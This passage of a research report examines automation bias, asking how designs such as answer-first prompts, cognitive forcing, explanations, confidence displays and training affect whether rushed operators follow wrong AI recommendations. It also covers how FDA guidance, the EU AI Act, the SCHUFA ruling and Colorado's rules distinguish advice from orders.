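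If operators should nearly always obey an order, designers could reasonably consider having the machine carry it out. Airbus already offers an autopilot and flight director function that it says helps crews follow resolution advisories. EUROCONTROL identified this function as the only barrier available to the crew that could reduce the danger once they fail to follow an advisory correctly. It prevents slow and weak responses, which are much more common than deliberate movements in the wrong direction.

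But automatic execution also removes the time in which a pilot might notice that the order is false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* warns that if collision avoidance and the autopilot both react to falsified data, the aircraft could oscillate dangerously or leave the crew confused about which mode it is in. A pilot expected to catch such cases needs a way to recognise them in the few seconds available.

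## Can advice stay open to challenge when there are only seconds to decide?

An operator can catch a wrong recommendation only by comparing it with something else, such as the outage list or their own view of the problem, which takes time. On screen (e), breaker 7 opens after 20 seconds, so if a safeguard made the operator stop and think for 30 seconds, the breaker would open before they could decide. A remedy also has to lower the following rate when the aid is wrong more than the following rate when it is right. Otherwise, it only makes people ignore the aid more often.

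### Deciding before the advice appears

If hurried people tend to keep whichever answer came first, one fix is to let them answer before the machine does. The second experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* tested this online with 316 people, who had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its recommendation alongside each case, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

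Some participants in each group also saw timers with suggested limits of 60 seconds per alien and another 20 seconds to reconsider a first answer, but nothing happened if they ran over.

| | Poor advice followed | Seconds per alien | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timers | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Own answer first, no timers | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Advice first, timers | 59% | 41 | 74% |
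| Own answer first, timers | 44% | 55 | 76% |

("Poor advice" includes the second-best medicines, which earned half a point.)

Without timers, whether people saw the advice first made no significant difference. With timers, those who saw it first followed significantly more poor advice but took 14 seconds less per alien. Showing the advice later therefore reduced reliance on poor advice under time pressure, when the extra 14 seconds are hardest to spare.

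Answering first did not clearly make people more accurate. People who answered first followed poor advice 15 percentage points less often, and 40% of the advice was poor, so answering first changed decisions for about six aliens in every 100. If people had chosen the best medicine in all six cases, their score would have risen by three to six points. It was only about two points higher, which is within the margin of error. Some people may have replaced the aid's mistakes with their own, or rejected more good advice. The paper doesn't report how often people followed the aid when it was right.

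Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what other work is waiting. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first gets through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers before seeing it gets through 22 and scores about 17. The faster worker also follows about seven pieces of poor advice, compared with four. That might be acceptable in a clinic with a long queue, but probably not in a control room where one wrong switching operation can black out a town.

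Some participants followed the aid much more than others, and how much they followed it in the first half of the session predicted how much they did in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw timers and a mixture of formats, the heavy followers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The other participants did about as well either way and were usually faster with the advice first. If this result holds up, a designer could use the slower, advice-second format only for heavy followers.

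In the paper's first experiment, the same people worked with and without timers, and they kept hurrying after the timers were removed. An operator who mostly handles urgent alarms may likewise rush one that allows ten minutes.

### Making people think before they accept

Asking operators for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement and makes people think before they accept advice. It adds work before operators accept a recommendation, whereas a required override adds work when they reject one.

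*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants, who had no deadline. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design asked people to answer before seeing the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third hid it until they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

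The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | About 72% | About 67% |
| Wrong advice followed | 64% | 48% |
| Correct answers when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Correct answers overall | 56% | 57% |

The first row is calculated from the published averages. With forcing, people followed both wrong and right advice less often, and the drop was about three times as large for wrong advice. But the aid was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Forcing would be more useful where following a wrong recommendation does much more damage than ignoring a right one.

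It also left most of the problem in place. People with no aid answered 49% of those questions correctly, so the forced group, when given wrong advice, still lost nearly half of the answers they might have got right. For the complete decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time rather than 30%, but the difference was not significant.

The paper's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them. Only the difference in complexity was significant, though the paper is often remembered for finding that people dislike being made to think. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a stronger sign of a conflict between comfort and vigilance.

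Mild irritation could still matter in an emergency, where people often disregard tools they find cumbersome or slow, as Hou and colleagues note. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, but their experiment doesn't establish that a click works as well as a 30-second wait. If it does, a designer with a 20-second limit should choose the click.

### Explanations that people read and couldn't use

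An explanation gives people something to check, but they have to read it while doing the task. Under a heavy workload, they may skip it, or read it and have no attention left to compare it with the evidence. Tatasciore and Loft's participants, who had a real deadline, benefited from seeing more of how the aid worked but still did worse when they had less time.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied a task that puts a heavy load on memory. The analysis included 126 online participants, who steered a ship around a simple radar-like screen and tried to identify which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. There was no countdown. From the sixth move, a program that counted suspicious movements highlighted the most likely culprit in yellow. Half of the participants also saw the reason for the highlight, for example that ship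 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

The explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the aid. They followed wrong highlights 74% of the time with the explanation and 68% without it. The published averages imply that they followed correct ones about 90% of the time either way. The explanation didn't improve accuracy, although people who saw it reported more trust in the aid.

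The participants don't seem to have ignored the text. When it first appeared, they paused for 2.3 seconds between moves, up from 1.7 seconds just before. Patton and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy remembering past movements to use the text, or that it added little to what they could already see. Participants who picked the right ship identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without an explanation.

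Participants would also have missed some errors even if they had read the explanations carefully. If a participant happened to steer in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, the program would count this as shadowing and reach the wrong verdict, even though its explanation was accurate.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. In the control room, "opening breaker 7 will bring line 14 down to 91%" doesn't meet that condition, because the operator would have to redo the calculation to check it, and the mistake isn't in the calculation. An operator can read "Outage records last updated yesterday at 18:00" in about a second and see that the problem is old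 data.

### Stating how sure the aid is

A confidence figure is even quicker to read. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people online, with no deadline, to judge whether someone's income was above or below $80,000. Most had help from a working machine-learning model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers picked the model's errors so that its confidence was suitably low for half of them and too high for the rest.

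Their statistical model implies roughly these following rates for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right:

| The AI's prediction | Confidence hidden | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 97% |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 61% | 49% |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 85% | 94% |

Showing the confidence figure helped people in the first two rows and hurt them in the third. Across all the wrong predictions, these effects roughly cancelled out. Participants who saw the confidence figure made 82.5% of their decisions correctly, significantly more than the 78.0% for people with no aid. Those who saw only the prediction made 79.0% correctly, which was not significantly better than having no aid.

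The researchers also tried showing how often the model had been right about similar people. The pattern was the same. The tendency to follow overconfident errors rose slightly less, but the two formats did not differ significantly on the wrong predictions.

So the value of a confidence figure depends on which errors the aid makes. An aid with stale outage records doesn't detect that anything is missing, so it could recommend opening breaker 7 with 98% confidence. That is an error of the third kind, and showing the figure would make the operator less likely to catch it.

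Showing operators how confident the AI is may help under a deadline too. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, it made the timed participants better at rejecting errors the AI had made with low confidence.

Graded alarms apply the same idea to warnings. They have several levels, rather than just on and off, to show how likely the danger is, such as amber for "possible" and red for "almost certain". The levels have to show likelihood, not severity, because a possible blackout and a certain but trivial overload call for different responses.

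In an invented example, an aid raises 100 alarms in a shift, of which 70 are right. The operator has time to check 40 and obeys the rest. If all the alarms look alike, the 60 unchecked ones will include about 18 false alarms. In a second version, the aid marks 60 alarms red, of which 57 are right, and 40 amber, of which 13 are right. An operator who checks the amber alarms and obeys the red ones follows only three false alarms, with no extra checking time. This works only if the operator checks the amber alarms, because one who learns to ignore them will miss 13 real problems.

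### Support that starts before the emergency

A designer can also move some of the thinking to a time when operators aren't rushed. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied this with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land when they couldn't reach their planned destination. Each of four groups of eight pilots used a different version of the same display.

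All four versions had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. The first had nothing else. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third never recommended an airport, but it highlighted possible problems at each one, such as a wet runway, both in normal flight and in the emergency. The fourth highlighted possible problems during normal flight and recommended airports in the emergency. The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning.

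In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg's airport and the aid recommended Hanover. It took no account of all the other aircraft heading there for the same reason. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
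| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group did significantly worse than the group with information alone. The difference between six and three could easily be chance in groups this small, so the table doesn't prove that earlier support protects pilots from a bad recommendation. But the two pilots in the recommendation group who avoided Hanover because of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and thought about the problem for themselves.

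The display's highlights also caused trouble because they marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots knew that the Berlin runway was fine but still found the red hard to ignore.

Earlier support didn't make pilots reject good advice. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, all 16 pilots with recommendations chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the airport that the aid ranked first. Nearly all the other pilots chose it too.

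It may also have saved time. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both kinds of support decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both kinds of support had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots who had not prepared for it had to check it first.

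All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, so we can learn nothing about errors from the urgent scenario. The Hamburg scenario measured errors, but without time pressure. Preparation also helped less when something unexpected happened. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept moving, and then had to reorient themselves.

One pilot compared good support to how captains should treat their first officers. A captain who says which airport they prefer will probably get agreement, so it is better to ask for the first officer's view before giving their own.

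In the control room, continuous support could be a map, on display all morning, that shows which lines are out of service. If the map used the same stale records as the aid, it would be wrong too, but the operator would have had hours to notice that it showed a line as live when they knew it was under maintenance.

### Training on the aid's failures

People who get direct answers from an aid may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Spatola describes research that linked help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, to greater reliance over time. That reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the aid later gave wrong guidance. Spatola's own summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

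Unaided skill can also suffer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, who did better with AI help but then did worse and gave up more often without it. Participants in the hostile-ship experiment were also less accurate after losing the aid than before they got it, though only two trials tested this. Neither study measured error detection directly, but an operator who can no longer do the task has little to compare a recommendation with.

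Training could counter this by letting operators experience the aid's failures in advance. It would take no time during an emergency beyond any extra checking it prompted. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while others were only told that failures might occur.

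Those who had experienced the failures later made fewer errors of omission but not of commission, and they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But a plausible explanation is that people learn to expect the kind of failure they have met. Experiencing a missed alarm teaches them to look for problems that the aid hasn't flagged, but gives them no reason to doubt its diagnoses or recommendations. To prepare operators for screen (e), a trainer would have to include some confident recommendations to open the wrong breaker.

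The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Training might still reduce it, and may partly explain why the West Point cadets switched to wrong answers less often than the public.

### Who has tested these remedies, and how fast

| Remedy | Source | Participants | Time limit |
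|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | Online | Timers for some, with no penalty for running over each puzzle's limit |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Online | None |
| Explanations | Patton and colleagues | Online | None |
| Stated confidence | Behzad and colleagues | Online | None |
| Support throughout the task | Zhang and colleagues | Professional pilots | No countdown, but some emergencies were urgent |

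The trauma experiment put professionals under an enforced countdown, and those who had already answered rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. But the professionals chose whether to answer early, and those who did may have been surer of the case. To test whether answering first protects clinicians, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to answer before seeing the recommendation, within the same 30-second limit.

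## How do regulators and employers separate advice from orders?

Whether a clinician has time to check a recommendation also affects how US law treats the software that makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded decision software for health professionals from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. Software that fails any criterion remains a device, and its developer may need FDA's permission to sell it.

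The first two criteria concern the data that the software uses. For example, it can't analyse medical images. The third and fourth roughly match the difference between presenting a recommendation as advice and presenting it as an order.

To meet the third criterion, software must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. It may list and rank possible treatments, but it may not give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A ranked list meets the criterion even if a hurried clinician reads only the first treatment.

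To meet the fourth criterion, software must let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

The guidance gives two versions of one program as an example. The first predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against it. The second predicts that risk over the next 24 hours, and FDA does intend to oversee it. A doctor who sees a high long-term risk can review the patient's records before prescribing anything, while one who sees a high risk for the next 24 hours may have to act before doing so.

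FDA hasn't set a fixed limit in hours. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion. Use in acute care doesn't determine whether software meets the criterion either, so developers have to guess how much time is enough. A sensible answer would depend on what the clinician has to check, since four hours is plenty for rereading a laboratory report but too short if the only real check is a test that takes a day.

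### One appropriate option

Under FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software had to offer more than one option to benefit from the agency's leniency, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley. Now, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion, so its developer is relying on a policy that FDA could revise.

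FDA also now considers time pressure only under the fourth criterion, not the third. The new leniency applies only to failures of the third criterion, so an urgent recommendation remains under FDA's oversight even if only one option is appropriate.

The leniency makes sense where the alternatives are plainly worse, because listing them would only give a doctor more to read. But the software can be wrong about whether good alternatives exist. In one of FDA's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when all others are highly improbable. If the program lacks a crucial test result, one of those "improbable" diagnoses may be correct, and the doctor won't see it on the screen. FDA recommends that software tell clinicians about missing or corrupted data, which would help here just as a date on the outage records would help the control room operator.

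### A 2004 paper

The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. For this it cites only a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, published by an aerospace institute. Cooley calls the FDA's position controversial because physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work and the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones.

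Later experiments, including those with pathologists and luggage screeners, gave mixed results on whether a deadline makes people rely more on an aid. These results are a better objection to the paper than its age, which is a weak objection by itself.

FDA can justify its reading of the fourth criterion without the claim about bias, because clinicians who have no time to review the basis for a recommendation can't review it, however sceptical they are. They may still be right to follow the recommendation if the software is more reliable than a rushed human. In that case, someone else has to test the software for safety before it reaches them, and FDA's oversight can provide that check.

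### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

Screen (e) in the invented control room could formally meet these requirements even if a proper check takes longer than the countdown, because the operator knows that the aid makes mistakes and can cancel its action. To judge whether the operator is "able to override" the aid in practice, a regulator would have to measure how long a proper check takes, as well as confirm that there is a cancel button.

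The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders decided whether to grant loans, so SCHUFA could argue that it made no decisions. The court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Leaving the final step to someone else is therefore not enough to make a score advice.

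It is harder to say how a court should recognise strong reliance. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be obeying the score, or it may be examining each application and usually reaching the same conclusion. A court could distinguish the two by looking at how the lender handled applications that showed the score was wrong.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, enacted as *Senate Bill 26-189*, tries to settle who must prove what about decisions in areas such as education and employment. Such decisions usually take days or weeks, so the rules are useful here as a model but have little to do with cockpits or control rooms.

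The Act applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from the Attorney General's office, proposed two standards for deciding when that happens. Both presumed influence if the output concerned the person being judged, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision matched it. (Either would also have excluded tools that only summarise, organise or present information, which resembles the distinction between a status display and a command display. A risk flag would probably have fallen on the command side, though, because "classification" was on the list of outputs that count.)

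The two standards differed in how an organisation could rebut the presumption. The first let it do so by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, which would have favoured designs that ask people for their own answer first. The second, which the Department chose for its October draft, let it do so by showing that the decision-maker had independently analysed other substantial information and had the knowledge and authority to act on it.

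*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that the draft confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the draft's presumption that the tool influenced the decision. Agreement alone doesn't show influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and an employer is in a much better position than a rejected applicant to record what the reviewer read.

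The Department adopted its final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted text, describes a presumption that applies once an employer reviews a score or recommendation before or during the decision. The Department seems to have dropped the condition that the decision must match the output. An employer can now offer a decision that goes against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption.

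The employer can also offer evidence that the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. The August proposal didn't list time. A recruiter with three hours to review 300 applications scored by an AI system, for example, has 36 seconds for each. The recruiter may have full authority to disagree with every score, but the employer would struggle to show that 36 seconds was enough to study a work sample.

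Staney describes a hiring example from the rules in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

A ranking can also affect who is hired before careful review begins. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of an employer that ranks several hundred applicants with an AI tool and a manager who mainly interviews those near the top. The manager might judge each interview independently and still never meet the best candidate if the tool ranked that person 150th.

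An employer that can't rebut the presumption must meet the Act's requirements, such as explaining the tool's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The applicant can then ask for a human review, though National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that this is required only where commercially reasonable. Staney adds that AI may not assist in that review. The reviewer is something like a second operator who hasn't seen the recommendation, but a reviewer who knows the first outcome may still be reluctant to overturn a colleague.

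The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules were not yet final in early December. The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the company has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and the Attorney General can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides that request.

### How a workplace turns advice into an order

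A hospital can buy software that FDA treats as advisory and turn its advice into orders without changing the code. For example, FDA lists drug-interaction notifications among the outputs that meet its third criterion. One hospital may show such a notification as a reminder, while another may block the prescription until the doctor phones a pharmacist, as the Philadelphia hospitals did. Managers can also make advice work like an order by how they treat people who refuse it.

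Suppose a manager decides that operators should decline no more than 5% of an aid's recommendations. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, operators must follow at least half of its wrong recommendations to meet the target, even if they never decline a correct one. An operator near the limit would have good reason to treat the next recommendation as an order.

Recording refusals can create the same pressure without a target. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an operator declines six of the wrong ones and four of the right ones. A supervisor who reviews only refusals will find four mistakes in ten cases and may conclude that the operator is too quick to overrule the aid. The supervisor won't see the four wrong recommendations that the operator followed. The operator can also avoid review by accepting every recommendation. Reviewing a random sample of accepted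 recommendations alongside the refusals would prevent this and show the supervisor both kinds of mistake.

Speed targets can make refusal harder even if nobody counts refusals, because a careful checker looks slow when the employer doesn't count checking as work. Staney, who has 20 years' experience in recruiting, writes that the industry tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they reached their decisions. The newsletter also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among those using several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing the systems had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said that this work appeared in their job description or performance goals.

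### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame, which clinicians in the trauma experiment mentioned, can also make people treat a recommendation as an order. That fear would be reasonable if colleagues judged a doctor who rejected good advice more harshly than one who followed bad advice. A doctor who overruled the system has to defend a personal judgement and can't say, as one who followed it could, that anyone would have done the same.

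A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *F* be the blame for following a wrong recommendation, *D* the blame for declining a right one, and *p* the operator's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will decline when:

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*F* + *D*)

If following a wrong recommendation and declining a right one attract equal blame, the operator declines whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If declining a right recommendation attracts four times as much blame, the operator has to be more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong before declining. Few people can become that sure in ten seconds. Fear of blame therefore raises the amount of evidence the operator needs, while the deadline limits how much they can gather.

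The opposite imbalance would lead operators to reject a lot of good advice. If following a wrong recommendation attracted four times as much blame as rejecting a correct one, operators would decline whenever they thought the recommendation had more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Ideally, the blame for each error would be proportional to the harm it causes patients, passengers or others.

These ratios are invented, and real ones would depend on the workplace and the law. How responsible people feel is a poor guide to the real ratios, because a court or a commanding officer might not agree. Researchers could test the effect of a review policy by giving two groups of clinicians the same cases, recommendations and deadline. They would tell one group that a committee would review every refusal, and the other that it would review a random sample of all their decisions. If the first group followed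 more wrong recommendations, the review policy would be the cause.

Employers that want operators to obey a system can say so openly, as aviation authorities do with collision alerts. A pilot who obeys an alert knows that the rules support that choice. An employer that calls its system advisory but punishes operators for rejecting its recommendations leaves them responsible for decisions they weren't really free to make.

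### Judging the label or the practice

| Test | What decides the matter | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's third and fourth criteria | The software's intended use, its output and the time available | A hospital that punishes refusals |
| Article 14 | Whether overseers are able to understand and override the system | Overseers who have the authority but not the time |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly others draw on a score | Heavy reliance that nobody has measured |
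| Colorado's rules | What the decision-maker saw, examined and had time for | A review that exists mainly on paper |

The FDA's test relies mainly on how the developer describes the product, although the agency also looks at what the software does. A regulator can therefore apply the test before any patient is at risk. Tests based on how people use a system can show that a manager has turned advice into an order, but usually only after people have used the system for a while, and only if someone has kept good records.

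Tests based on practice also give employers a reason to create records that suggest independent review. Decisions against the AI's output can help a Colorado employer rebut the presumption, so an employer might encourage its reviewers to disagree occasionally. A recruiter who rejects two highly scored candidates a month to satisfy the legal department harms those candidates and is no more independent than a recruiter who accepts every score.

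A requirement to test with planted errors would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can independently review a recommendation, but officials said at the FDA briefing that the agency has no specific recommendations for such tests. A developer could give clinicians a realistic deadline and workload, include some wrong recommendations that clinicians could detect from the available records, and report how often they followed the right and the wrong ones. A hospital could repeat the test after installing the software, using its own override steps and rules about who has to explain a refusal. If clinicians followed far more wrong recommendations in the hospital than in the developer's test, the hospital would have good reason to look at its own rules first.
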